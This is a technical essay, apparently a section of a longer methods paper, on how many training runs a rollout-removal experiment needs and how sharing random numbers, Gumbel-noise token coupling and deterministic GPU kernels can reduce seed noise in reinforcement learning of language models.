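$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the true removal effect and $s$ is the standard deviation of the readout between runs, including evaluation error. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$. The formula assumes that both groups have the same spread and that the group averages are roughly normally distributed.

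The three planted-behaviour runs have a spread of $s=0.30$. With that spread, detecting an effect of 0.30 takes about 16 runs per group, while an effect of 0.01 takes about 14,100 per group, or 28,200 in all. The required number of runs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect 30 times smaller needs 900 times as many runs.

The value of 0.30 is only illustrative. By the standard calculation for three observations, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.5, the maximum for a rate between 0 and 1. Detecting an effect of 0.01 would then take between 3,800 and 39,200 runs per group. A less noisy readout requires far fewer runs. With $s=0.05$, the same effect needs 392 runs per group, and with $s=0.005$, about the spread in the code experiment's larger models, the formula gives only four. Groups that small need a few more runs because the experimenter also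 has to estimate $s$ from them.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* likewise calculates that about 11 seeds per group are needed to detect its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Both figures match the formula with a standard deviation of about five points. These effects came from changing a data set or a training recipe, and removing one rollout would normally have a much smaller effect.

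### Removing episodes in groups

An experimenter can make the effect larger by removing several episodes at once. If $k$ episodes each change the readout by the same amount in the same direction, and their effects add up, removing all of them changes it $k$ times as much. Seed noise stays about the same if the removed episodes are a small part of the data, because each retraining is still a single run with its own random variation. The number of runs needed then falls by a factor of $k^2$. Removing thirty episodes with an effect of 0.01 each would change the readout by 0.30 and reduce the number of runs needed per group from 14,100 to 16.

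Removing a group of episodes helps less when they push the readout in opposite directions. Suppose a language model uses a certain word in two responses to different questions, and GRPO gives one response a positive advantage, making the word more likely, and the other a negative advantage, making it less likely. Removing both could leave the word's rate almost unchanged even though each affected it. In a group chosen at random, with effects as likely to be positive as negative, the total effect typically grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$, so the number of runs needed falls only by a factor of $k$. Choosing episodes that an attribution method scores as pushing in the same direction should do better, if the scores are right.

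The square-root rule also gives a rough estimate of single-example effects in the experiments of Vary and colleagues. If the effects of separate examples add up, the variation between random halves of $N$ examples has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N}/2$ times the typical effect of one example. With the measured noise-to-signal ratios, this puts seed noise at about 200 times the effect of one image for CIFAR-10, 50 times the effect of one example for BERT, and 20 times the effect of one passage for GPT-2. Real effects don't add up exactly, so these are only orders of magnitude, but they show how an experiment can have a good signal when half the data changes and almost none when one item does.

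The effect of removing several episodes together may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. It can be much larger when the episodes are near copies of each other. In other cases it is smaller, because a behaviour rate cannot fall below zero. Removing very many episodes also changes the training itself, for example by leaving fewer rollouts for each update.

### What a null result from a few seeds is worth

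Suppose an experimenter trains three models with an episode and three without it, and the two averages come out equal. With $s=0.30$, the 95% confidence interval for the removal effect runs from about −0.68 to +0.68. The result is compatible both with no effect and with the episode causing most of the behaviour. If the true effect were 0.30, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it more than three times in four. A permutation test, which compares the observed difference with every possible regrouping of the runs, could never detect it at the 5% level, because six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 0.1.

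A statistically significant result from too few runs is also unreliable. With 16 runs per group and a true effect of 0.01, a measured difference must exceed about 0.21 in either direction to be significant. Any such result overstates the size of the effect at least twentyfold, and about 40% of such results have the wrong sign.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an effect that appeared only when they averaged over many runs. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, removed single examples, and compared the measured changes with the predictions of an attribution method that differentiates through the whole training run. Across individual runs the correlation was close to zero, but it rose as they averaged over more seeds and approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds. Removing an example did shift the average, as the method had predicted, but the shift was tiny compared with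 the spread between runs. Averaging alone was enough to reveal it, even though the full-data and edited runs used independent seeds. Hundreds of runs per removal are practical for this network because it trains in 580 short steps.

To show that an episode has little influence, an experimenter needs an interval narrow enough to exclude every effect that would matter. With $s=0.30$, an interval of ±0.05 requires about 277 runs per group, and even that interval would not rule out an effect of 0.01.

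## Sharing random numbers between the original and the edited run

The figure of 28,200 runs to detect an effect of 0.01 assumes that the runs with the episode and the runs without it share no random numbers. Simulation researchers often share random numbers between runs so that they need fewer of them. For example, an epidemiologist can simulate an outbreak with and without a vaccine using the same random draws, so that an unlucky early infection occurs in both simulations. Much of the random variation then cancels when the epidemiologist subtracts one result from the other. These shared draws are called common random numbers, and using them is called coupling the runs.

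Let $A$ be the readout of the edited run and $B$ the readout of the original run. The variance of the measured effect is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance measures how closely the two readouts rise and fall together from seed to seed, and it is zero for independent runs. If both readouts have variance $s^2$ and their correlation is $r$, the right-hand side becomes $2s^2(1-r)$, which is $(1-r)$ times the variance for independent runs. The number of pairs needed shrinks by the same factor:

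$$n \approx 15.7\,(1-r)\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

With $s=0.30$ and $r=0.9$, detecting an effect of 0.01 takes about 1,410 pairs, or 2,820 runs. That is a tenth of the runs the independent design needs, but still a lot of training. A correlation of 0.5 would save only half the runs, and 16 pairs would be enough only if the correlation were about 0.999. A negative correlation would make the coupled design worse than the independent one.

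Coupling does not bias the average effect as long as each run, taken alone, has the same distribution of outcomes as it would with fresh random numbers. This is because the mean of $A-B$ is the mean of $A$ minus the mean of $B$, however the two are correlated. An edited run that copied the original's tokens instead of sampling from its own policy would break this condition. Sharing draws among the rollouts inside one run would also break it, because that changes how the run trains.

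In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) shared random draws within a run to try to improve training. All the rollouts for one task met the same tool failures, which made their rewards easier to compare. Sharing didn't change the distribution of any individual rollout, but Sakib shows that it can change the expected update when the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. In one small worked example, sharing cut the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the gradient. A removal test should therefore share draws between the original and edited runs but keep the rollouts within each run independent.

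The original and edited runs should also share random numbers during evaluation. In the planted-behaviour study, evaluation error made up about 0.008 of a total variance of 0.09. Even if the trained models' true rates were perfectly correlated, evaluating them with separate draws would limit the correlation between the measured rates to about 0.91. The experimenter can also reduce evaluation error by sampling many more responses, with or without shared draws.

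### Why reusing the seed is not enough

Starting two runs with the same seed gives them the same sequence of random numbers. An ordinary generator supplies the next number in the sequence at each request, so the runs stay aligned only while they make the same number of requests. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives an example from epidemiology. A simulation uses its first random number to decide whether person 1 catches a disease. If so, the second number sets the incubation time, and the third decides whether person 2 catches the disease. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program no longer needs an incubation time, so it uses the second number for person 2 instead of the third. This can change person 2's outcome even though nothing about person 2 has changed.

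Deleting an episode from a reinforcement learning run misaligns the random numbers used afterward. Suppose the program shuffles a batch of 64 rollouts using one random number for each. With one rollout gone, the shuffle takes 63 numbers. The first token of the next round then gets the number that the original run used at the end of its shuffle, the second token gets the number that the original run used for the first, and so on for the rest of training. The later responses would differ even if the policy had not changed. Buffalo and colleagues warn that misaligned draws can produce a negative covariance between the two runs, in which case reusing the seed increases the variance of the difference between them.

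Leaving the removed rollout in the shuffle with zero weight prevents this first shift in the random numbers. But if a response in the edited run ends one token early, every later response that uses the same stream gets different numbers than it did in the original run. Using separate streams for prompts, tokens and minibatches keeps a shift in one from affecting the others, but it doesn't prevent shifts within the token stream.

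This kind of error can be hard to foresee. In *Gumbel Substitution*, Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) trained a language model on rollouts from computers they did not control, and used shared random noise to check which tokens the trainer's own copy of the model would have chosen. Their first version found its place in the noise by counting calls to the sampler. When vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, interrupted a request and resumed it later, the counter reset to zero and the noise no longer matched. They fixed this by reading the token's position from the request.

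### Tying each draw to an event

Buffalo and colleagues' remedy is to make each random number depend on the event that uses it, and not on how many numbers came before. They use a counter-based generator, which is a function that takes a seed and a label and always returns the same number for the same pair. For a removal experiment, the procedure is:

1. Give every random event a label that will be the same in both runs. For a token, the label can consist of the round, the prompt's identifier, the sample index (which of the answers to that prompt this is) and the token's position.
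2. Hash the label, which turns it into a number of fixed size.
3. Pass the seed and the hashed label to the generator, and use the result for that event only.
4. Build the labels in the same way in the edited run. If an event no longer happens, its number goes unused and no other event is affected.

The extra computation is modest. Buffalo and colleagues cite tests in which one such generator, Philox, was about half as fast as a standard generator and another, Threefry, was about 5% faster. These figures exclude the time to build complicated labels.

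If a label contains too little information, separate events get the same random draws. Without the sample index, all the answers in a GRPO group would use the same draws and be identical. Their rewards would then be equal (unless the grader is itself random), and the group would contribute nothing to the update. Without the round, a question that came up twice would get the same draws both times. A label also must not contain anything that the removal can change, such as the current average reward or a rollout's position in a list that is renumbered after a deletion. Permanent identifiers avoid this problem.

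The choice of labels also determines which events in the two runs share random numbers. If a token's label includes the text before it as well as its position, two responses get unrelated noise as soon as they differ. With position alone, they continue to share noise, so the same words may appear in both again after a one-word difference. Both choices give each run the correct distribution, but the correlation between the runs may differ.

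Tools and simulated environments need their own labels. Sakib labels a tool failure by the tool, the resource it acts on and how many times the agent has already made that kind of call, and uses a separate label for random grading errors. The tool failure label leaves out the wording of the request, so an agent can't avoid an outage by rephrasing. Fanucci and El Hassani number positions by counting only the model's own tokens, so a longer reply from a tool does not shift the noise for later tokens.

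Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, write an episode in a form that shows what the two runs share:

$$a_i=\pi_\theta(x_i,\epsilon_i),\qquad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,a_i,u_i)$$

The action $a_i$ depends on the situation $x_i$, the policy's parameters $\theta$ and the policy's noise $\epsilon_i$. The next situation depends on the current one, the action and the environment's noise $u_i$. Coupled runs use the same $\epsilon_i$ and $u_i$ and differ only in $\theta$ and its effects. For a robot whose policy outputs an average motor command and a spread, the action is the average plus the spread times $\epsilon_i$, so a small change in the policy changes the action only slightly. Tokens are harder to couple because they are discrete, so a small change in the policy can switch the choice from one token to another.

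### A coupled removal run

The pseudocode below restarts training from the round $R$ that contains the removed rollout, gives that rollout zero weight, and collects later rollouts with the edited policy.

```
draw(seed, label)  = counter_based_uniform(seed, hash(label))
noise(seed, label) = -log(-log(draw(seed, label)))

respond(policy, prompt, seed, label):
    text = prompt;  t = 0
    repeat until the response ends:
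        logits = policy(text)
        token  = the v with the largest
                 logits[v] + noise(seed, ("token", label, t, v))
        append token to text;  t = t + 1
        if token completes a tool call:
            k = number of earlier calls to this tool and resource
            u = draw(seed, ("env", label, tool, resource, k))
            append environment_reply(call, u) to text    # t stays put
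    return text

continue_training(saved, seed, removed):
    policy, optimizer, rollouts = saved      # as they stood in round R
    for round = R to last_round:
        if round > R:
            prompts  = the P prompts with the smallest
                       draw(seed, ("prompt", round, prompt.id))
            rollouts = for each prompt and each i = 1 to G:
                       respond(policy, prompt, seed,
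                               (round, prompt.id, i)), with its reward
        compute advantages from all rollouts
        weight = 0 for the removed rollout, 1 for every other
        for pass = 1 to K:
            sort rollouts by draw(seed, ("batch", round, pass, rollout.id))
            for each block of b rollouts in that order:
                update policy with sum(weight * gradient) / b
    answers = for each probe and each j = 1 to m:
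              respond(policy, probe, seed, ("eval", probe.id, j))
    return the share of answers that show the behaviour

for s = 1 to n:
    diff[s] = continue_training(saved, s, removed = z)
            - continue_training(saved, s, removed = none)
effect         = mean(diff)
standard_error = standard_deviation(diff) / sqrt(n)
```

Sorting items by independent random numbers produces a random order, just as shuffling does, but each item has its own number, so removing one doesn't reorder the rest. The removed rollout also keeps its place in its minibatch, so the others stay in the same minibatches as in the original run. To delete the rollout instead of giving it zero weight, an experimenter can recompute the advantages without it and leave its place empty. In fixed-buffer replay, the later rounds load the old rollouts, so only the minibatch order and the evaluation need shared draws.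 If the model uses dropout, its draws need labels too.

The standard error must come from the differences within pairs. Treating the two sets of readouts as independent groups would lose the precision gained by pairing.

Buffalo and colleagues suggest checking the labels with a placebo, a change that uses extra random numbers but should affect nothing. If the results differ, some label is wrong, although matching results don't prove that every label is right. In GRPO without a penalty for drift, a natural placebo is to give zero weight to one answer in a group whose rewards are all equal. This should leave the final model unchanged, apart from rounding differences in the hardware.

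A small pilot can estimate the spread of the differences, but the estimate may be misleading. Coupled runs could end almost identically for most seeds and very differently for a few. A pilot of five pairs might then show only differences near zero and miss the rare large ones, which account for most of the average effect and nearly all of the variance.

### Coupling the choice of token

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two standard ways of choosing a token at random. Inverse-CDF sampling divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a uniform random number. The Gumbel-max method adds separate random noise to each token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is $-\log(-\log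 U)$, where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Both methods choose each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, so both satisfy the condition for an unbiased comparison, but they differ in how often two slightly different policies choose the same token from the same draws.

Suppose the original policy gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, and the edited policy gives them 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The removal has moved a tenth of the probability from C to A. With inverse-CDF sampling in the order A, B, C, the original policy chooses B when the draw is between 0.10 and 0.60, and the edited policy chooses B when it is between 0.20 and 0.70. A draw of 0.65 therefore gives C in the original run and B in the edited run, although B's probability has not changed. The two runs disagree on 20% of draws in this order, but would disagree on only 10% in the order A, C,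 B.

For shared Gumbel noise, *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) gives the probability that both policies choose token $i$, where $p$ and $q$ are their two sets of probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{both choose } i)=\frac{1}{\sum_j \max\left(p_j/p_i,\; q_j/q_i\right)}$$

This comes to 0.10 for A, about 0.455 for B and 0.30 for C, so the runs disagree about 14.5% of the time.

| How the two runs choose the token | Chance that they differ |
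|---|---|
| Separate random draws | 61% |
| Shared draw, inverse-CDF, order A, B, C | 20% |
| Shared draw, inverse-CDF, order A, C, B | 10% |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 14.5% |
| Lowest possible | 10% |

The lowest possible disagreement rate is the total variation distance (TV) between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their token probabilities. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) shows that sharing Gumbel noise keeps the rate to at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}/(1+\mathrm{TV})$, less than twice the minimum, even though each run samples without access to the other's probabilities. Reaching the minimum for every pair of policies would require using the original run's probabilities to sample each token in the edited run.

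Inverse-CDF sampling did well here with one token order, but it has no such guarantee, and the problem grows with the vocabulary. If 50 tokens each have a probability of 2% and one percentage point moves from the last token to the first, all 49 boundaries between tokens shift by 0.01, so the two runs disagree on 49% of draws. Most of these disagreements swap a token for its neighbour even though neither token's probability has changed. With Gumbel noise, such a swap is impossible because both tokens keep the same totals, and the runs disagree on less than 2% of draws.

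Fanucci and El Hassani compared copies of one language model that differed only in numerical details. At positions where the most likely token had a probability below 0.99, copies with ordinary arithmetic in the output layer chose different tokens 3.7% of the time under inverse-CDF sampling and 1.6% under Gumbel noise. These rates were 2.2% and 0.85% with more precise arithmetic in that layer, and 8.1% and 3.9% with weights compressed to eight bits. Removing a rollout also changes the logits slightly, though not necessarily in the same pattern, so these results support using Gumbel noise but don't predict the disagreement rate in a removal test.

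*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, under both kinds of sampling, responses from Llama 3 8B were closer to the original text when the noise was reused than when it was redrawn. According to *DiFR* (2025), vLLM and most other modern inference programs already sample with Gumbel noise, so the experimenter only has to replace the source of the noise. Gumbel sampling needs one random number for every token in the vocabulary at every position, but Fanucci and El Hassani's optimized code produced the noise for 64 positions in 0.12 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

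The choice of method does not change the average removal effect, but it can change the effect in a single run. In the three-token example, a run that originally chose C might, after the removal, choose B under one method and C under the other. Kim and colleagues note that several noise models can fit the same environment and policy equally well, so there is no unique answer to what a particular run would have done without a rollout. An experimenter who reports a single-run effect with resampling should therefore also report how they coupled the runs.

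### Paired removals in GPT-2

*LoRIF* also shared random draws between runs. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one GPT-2 model on the full data and 50 models with a single sequence removed, for 2,550 runs in total. The runs used supervised fine-tuning, so the training data did not depend on the model. *LoRIF* picked the 50 sequences at random before computing any scores.

All 51 runs for a seed shared their starting weights, the order of data in each of three passes and the division into minibatches of eight. When a run omitted a sequence, the minibatch that would have included it shrank to seven, and the rest of the schedule did not change. The researchers also turned on deterministic algorithms and turned off dropout and a faster but less precise arithmetic mode.

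*LoRIF* then measured how each removal changed the loss on 487 held-out passages and averaged the changes over the 50 seeds. For each passage, it ranked the 50 removals by measured change and by attribution score, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.397 (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) for *LoRIF* and 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377) for LoGRA, the older method it builds on. These intervals reflect only the choice of passages, so removing a different set of 50 sequences could shift both results by more than the intervals suggest.

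For a given passage, subtracting the full-data loss doesn't change the order of the 50 results, because it lowers them all by the same amount. The ranking is more precise because the 50 edited runs share random draws with one another. The full-data models are still needed to compute the scores and to measure the size and sign of each effect.

A correlation of 0.4 could mean that the scores are only moderately accurate, or that the measured effects are still noisy after 50 seeds. The experiment shows that paired removal is workable for a small model, but it had no unpaired runs for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the pairing helped.

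A second test in *LoRIF* removed much larger groups from a training set of 232,585 passages, with three shared seeds. It deleted the chosen passages from a common random order and moved later passages up to fill the gaps, so later minibatches changed and training took fewer steps. Removing the quarter of the data that LoRIF scored as most helpful raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 13.1, but part of that rise came from the shorter training. Removing LoGRA's choices raised it by 12.7, and this comparison between methods is fairer because both removed the same number of passages.

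### How much variance pairing removed in simulations

Two simulation studies measured the benefit of shared random numbers directly, although neither measured the influence of training data. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) simulated an economy in which a government and 100 households learn by reinforcement learning. Sharma trained the system with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for each version. Across three training objectives, the correlation between the two versions was 0.92 to 0.99 for economic output per person and 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality. By Sharma's formula, which divides the number of runs by one minus the correlation, the 44 paired runs were equivalent to about 140 to 6,300 independent runs.

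Analysing the runs as pairs could determine whether an effect was visible. When the government aimed for both high output and low inequality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. Sharma's paired analysis gave a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052 for the reduction. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval, which then ranged from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018.

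Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few broad tax regimes the government learns, and that adding a basic income only adjusts policy within that regime. This is encouraging because the correlation between runs with the same seed lasted through all of training. But part of that correlation may come from shared starting weights, which language model runs normally have anyway because they start from the same checkpoint. Their remaining seed noise comes mostly from sampling and data order, which may be harder to keep aligned.

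The largest reduction in variance comes from a much shorter comparison. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) introduces a simulator in which eight agents fight a spreading fire. The simulator can return to any saved moment and replay it without one agent's action. Moghaddasi did this for every agent at 32 moments, with 256 pairs of random draws for each moment, and measured how much burning the action prevented in the next step. The variance was 934 times larger with separate draws for the fire than with shared ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.999 between the paired outcomes. Fighting the fire cannot increase burning in that step, but the action appeared harmful in 46.9% of samples with separate draws and in none with shared draws.

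Shared random draws were not enough to compare actions reliably over a longer horizon. Moghaddasi replayed 20 alternative actions to the end of the episode, using the same draws for each. With 16 replays per action, the error was about as large as the differences between actions. For one set of trained agents, even 256 replays per action did not give a reliable ranking.

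## Why coupled runs drift apart

Small differences have longer to grow in a training run than in one episode of the wildfire simulator, because each round's rollouts change the policy that collects the next round's rollouts.

Suppose an experimenter removes one right answer from a GRPO group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 by changing its advantage from +1 to 0. The retrained policy's weights then differ slightly from the original's. In the next round, both policies answer another question with the same random draws, and three of the four answers come out identical. In the fourth, two tokens were nearly tied, and the small difference in weights reverses their order, which turns a right answer into a wrong one. The group's rewards change from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 1, 0, 0, 0, and its advantages from +1, −1, −1, +1 to +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58. The absolute changes in advantage add up to about 3.2, compared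 with 1 for the removal, and the update also trains on different text after the flipped token. The following round starts with a larger gap between the policies, so more tokens flip.

### How long a response stays identical

Suppose the two policies differ by a total variation distance of 0.001 at every token, given the same text so far. The best token-by-token coupling makes them sample the same token with probability 0.999. Two 1,000-token responses are then identical with probability $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$.

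Shared Gumbel noise has a weaker guarantee. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* derives it by showing that both policies choose token $j$ with probability at least $\min(p_j,q_j)/\sum_i\max(p_i,q_i)$. The smaller probabilities sum to $1-\mathrm{TV}$ and the larger ones to $1+\mathrm{TV}$, so

$$\Pr(\text{same token})\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_j\min(p_j,q_j)}{\sum_i\max(p_i,q_i)}=\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{1+\mathrm{TV}}$$

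Over 1,000 tokens this guarantees only $(0.999/1.001)^{1000}\approx 0.14$. No method that samples each run without access to the other's probabilities can guarantee more for every pair of policies. In practice, Gumbel noise often does better than this guarantee. It matches the best coupling when only two tokens have nonzero probability, and in tests with Gemma language models it often came close.

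If a round contains 256 responses of 1,000 tokens each, the total variation distance per token would have to be about 0.0000027 for an even chance that all the responses stay identical, even with the best token-by-token coupling.

Coupling whole responses can do better. Under the standard rule for the best coupling, the experimenter keeps the original response with probability $\min(1, Q/P)$, where $P$ and $Q$ are a response's probabilities under the original and edited policies. Otherwise, the experimenter samples new responses from the edited policy, accepting each with probability $\max(0, 1-P/Q)$, until one is accepted. This preserves the edited policy's distribution and requires an average of one new response per original response.

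The advantage of whole-response coupling over token-by-token coupling depends on where the probability moves. If two tokens are equally likely at every position and the edited policy shifts 0.001 of probability towards the first, whole-response coupling keeps about 97.5% of 1,000-token responses identical, while token-by-token coupling keeps 37%. If the 0.001 goes to a token that the original policy never uses, both methods keep 37%. When whole-response coupling rejects a response, it also loses the shared opening that token-by-token coupling would have preserved.

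### How fast training runs separate

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small differences grow in supervised training, where the data stay fixed. They copied a network during training, changed the copy slightly, and trained both with the same data order and deterministic arithmetic. At the end they measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. A high barrier means the networks have reached different solutions.

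For an image classifier trained from random weights, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same kind of change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier.

Pretrained networks were far more stable, which is encouraging for language models, but more pretraining did not always help. On two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. They also found that neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights grew exponentially, so a single growth rate fitted to the first few rounds could predict later ones poorly.

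In reinforcement learning, the training data can diverge too. Nagarajan and colleagues trained five agents on Breakout that differed only in GPU rounding. The agents had identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps, but by the end of training the standard deviation of their scores was 12.4% of the mean. When the game repeated actions at random, with different draws for each agent, their experiences diverged almost immediately and the standard deviation was 37.7% of the mean. These agents still shared seeds for exploration and minibatches, but that did little to keep them alike once they were in different situations. This is a good reason to share the environment's random draws as well as the policy's.

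The closest evidence for language models comes from *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression that equals a given value. The reward depended on solving the puzzle, and the main measure was how often the model admitted failure when it had failed. After 300 steps, this rate ranged from 0.257 to 0.903 across 20 seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.185.

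Feng and colleagues then fixed the seed and changed only how many responses the program processed at a time when adding up the gradient. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference. Yet across six settings, the admission rate ranged from 0.186 to 0.848 and the share of puzzles solved from 0.327 to 0.463. The standard deviation of the admission rate was about 0.25, at least as large as across different seeds. For the share of puzzles solved, it was 0.052 across the six settings and 0.047 across seeds.

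By step 300, sharing a seed had no detectable benefit. This is strong evidence that rounding-sized changes can undo coupling, but it comes from six runs with one seed. Those runs also used ordinary random streams, and tying random draws to individual tokens might have kept the runs similar for longer.

Some readouts are much less sensitive. Feng and colleagues taught models to open with "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 0.90 across runs, but 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at step 300 when a marker in the prompt determined it. Among runs that had trained for 150 steps with a penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed answers, keeping the penalty on roughly halved the later spread in admission rates. Such a penalty could keep coupled runs closer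 together, but the test would then measure removal effects under a different training algorithm.

Accuracy may also stay correlated for longer. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained models with two algorithms, GRPO and VEPO, using the same three seeds for each. The reported spreads and paired differences imply that the two algorithms' average math accuracies had a correlation across seeds of about 0.98 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.81 for a 7-billion-parameter model. With only three pairs, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

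Nobody appears to have published an experiment that involved removing one rollout from a language model's reinforcement learning run, coupling the later draws token by token, and measuring how the correlation changes from round to round. Nobody seems to have measured the TV that removing one rollout causes at a typical token either, so the 0.001 above is only an illustration.

### Rounding differences

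Even if two runs share every random draw, rounding can make them diverge. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. GPU routines, called kernels, add up thousands of terms, and when a program runs a language model, the order of addition often depends on how many requests the program is processing together.

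Once a response in the edited run ends earlier or later than it did in the original run, the two runs' batches no longer match. Responses that the removal has not otherwise affected then get slightly different logits, which may change some of their tokens.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran the same prompts through a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model singly and in batches of 50. The largest logit change averaged 0.28, and the most likely token changed on 1.0% of prompts. They prove that, at temperature 1, the TV is at most half the largest logit change, so a removal that moves no logit by more than 0.002 cannot cause a TV above 0.001. A change of 0.28 allows a TV of up to 0.14, but the actual TV is usually much lower because the largest change may affect a token that the model would almost never choose. Rounding differences like these could still easily outweigh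 the effect of removing one rollout.

Small changes to logits add up over a long response. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at three levels of server load, always taking the most likely token. With the standard settings of SGLang, a widely used inference engine, varying the load changed the text for 790 problems and the final answer for 33.

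Most language-model training also uses two programs, a fast inference engine to collect rollouts and a training engine to compute gradients. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces their disagreements to differences in number formats, kernels and the order of addition. When Wu and Xu sampled tokens in one engine and scored them in another at higher precision, the two probabilities differed by more than 5% for 11.5% of tokens. This implies an average TV of at least 0.0029 between two copies of the same model.

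Such a mismatch can make training collapse, but it does not by itself make a run unrepeatable. If the two engines disagree in the same way each time, repeated runs still produce the same final model. The mismatch adds noise to a removal test when it varies with the batch or the hardware.

### Systems that replay bit for bit

Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in an order that does not depend on the other requests. Thinking Machines Lab published a set in 2025, and the inference engines SGLang and vLLM now have modes built on the same idea. These kernels do not fully solve the problem when several GPUs share each layer of a model, because changing the number of GPUs changes how the program divides the sums.

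Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solved this with tree-based invariant kernels, which they first released in November 2025. The kernels add numbers in pairs, then add the pair totals in pairs, and so on, following the same tree however many GPUs hold the numbers. They tested four models with up to 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. On one set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 12 different outputs per problem with ordinary kernels, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels, and one with the tree-based kernels. In a GRPO run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rollout and training engines also agreed exactly, although one split the model across four GPUs and the other did not.

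Detent, which Xin and colleagues released in November 2026, is much faster. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the engine switches between them as the batch changes. Detent analyses the program that chooses the kernel, finds the few values through which the batch affects that choice, and sets them to constants before the engine starts.

| System | Models tested | What matched bit for bit | Cost compared with standard settings |
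|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outputs across different batches | 1.67 to 10.3 times the latency per token |
| Tree-based invariant kernels | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Outputs across batch sizes and GPU counts | 22% to 63% more latency, measured on Qwen3-8B |
| Detent, ordinary serving | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outputs across different batches | 4% to 17% more latency per token |
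| Detent, seeded rollouts | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | All 512 rollouts for each model | 8% to 16% lower throughput |

In a 100-step training run on Llama-3.1-8B, Detent's training engine exactly reproduced the rollout engine's probability for every token. Collecting rollouts took 3% longer per token than with standard settings. In a test designed to expose instability, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 under standard settings. The Detent run stayed stable and reached 0.843, but took 18% longer per token.

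These results make exact arithmetic practical for removal tests, although Detent's guarantee holds only for one model on one hardware and software setup. Replaying a whole training run exactly is harder than replaying rollouts, because gradients and optimizer updates must also be repeatable. Feng and colleagues repeated whole runs, and all five repeats matched exactly.

### Checks for a coupled study

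The first check is a null run, which goes through the whole removal procedure without removing anything. It should reproduce the original run's final weights exactly. Comparing the weights after every round shows which round any mismatch begins in. *GzDRL* (2026) reports a similar check in a simulated hovering task, where the learning curves of five PPO runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs with different seeds spread widely. A null run may still fail. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that GPU nondeterminism made post-training runs differ even when they had the same starting model, seed and division of work across GPUs.

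A null run that reproduces the original exactly does not rule out drift from batch-dependent kernels. Both runs process the same batches, so these kernels round the same way in each. The rounding differs only when a removal changes some response and the batches stop matching.

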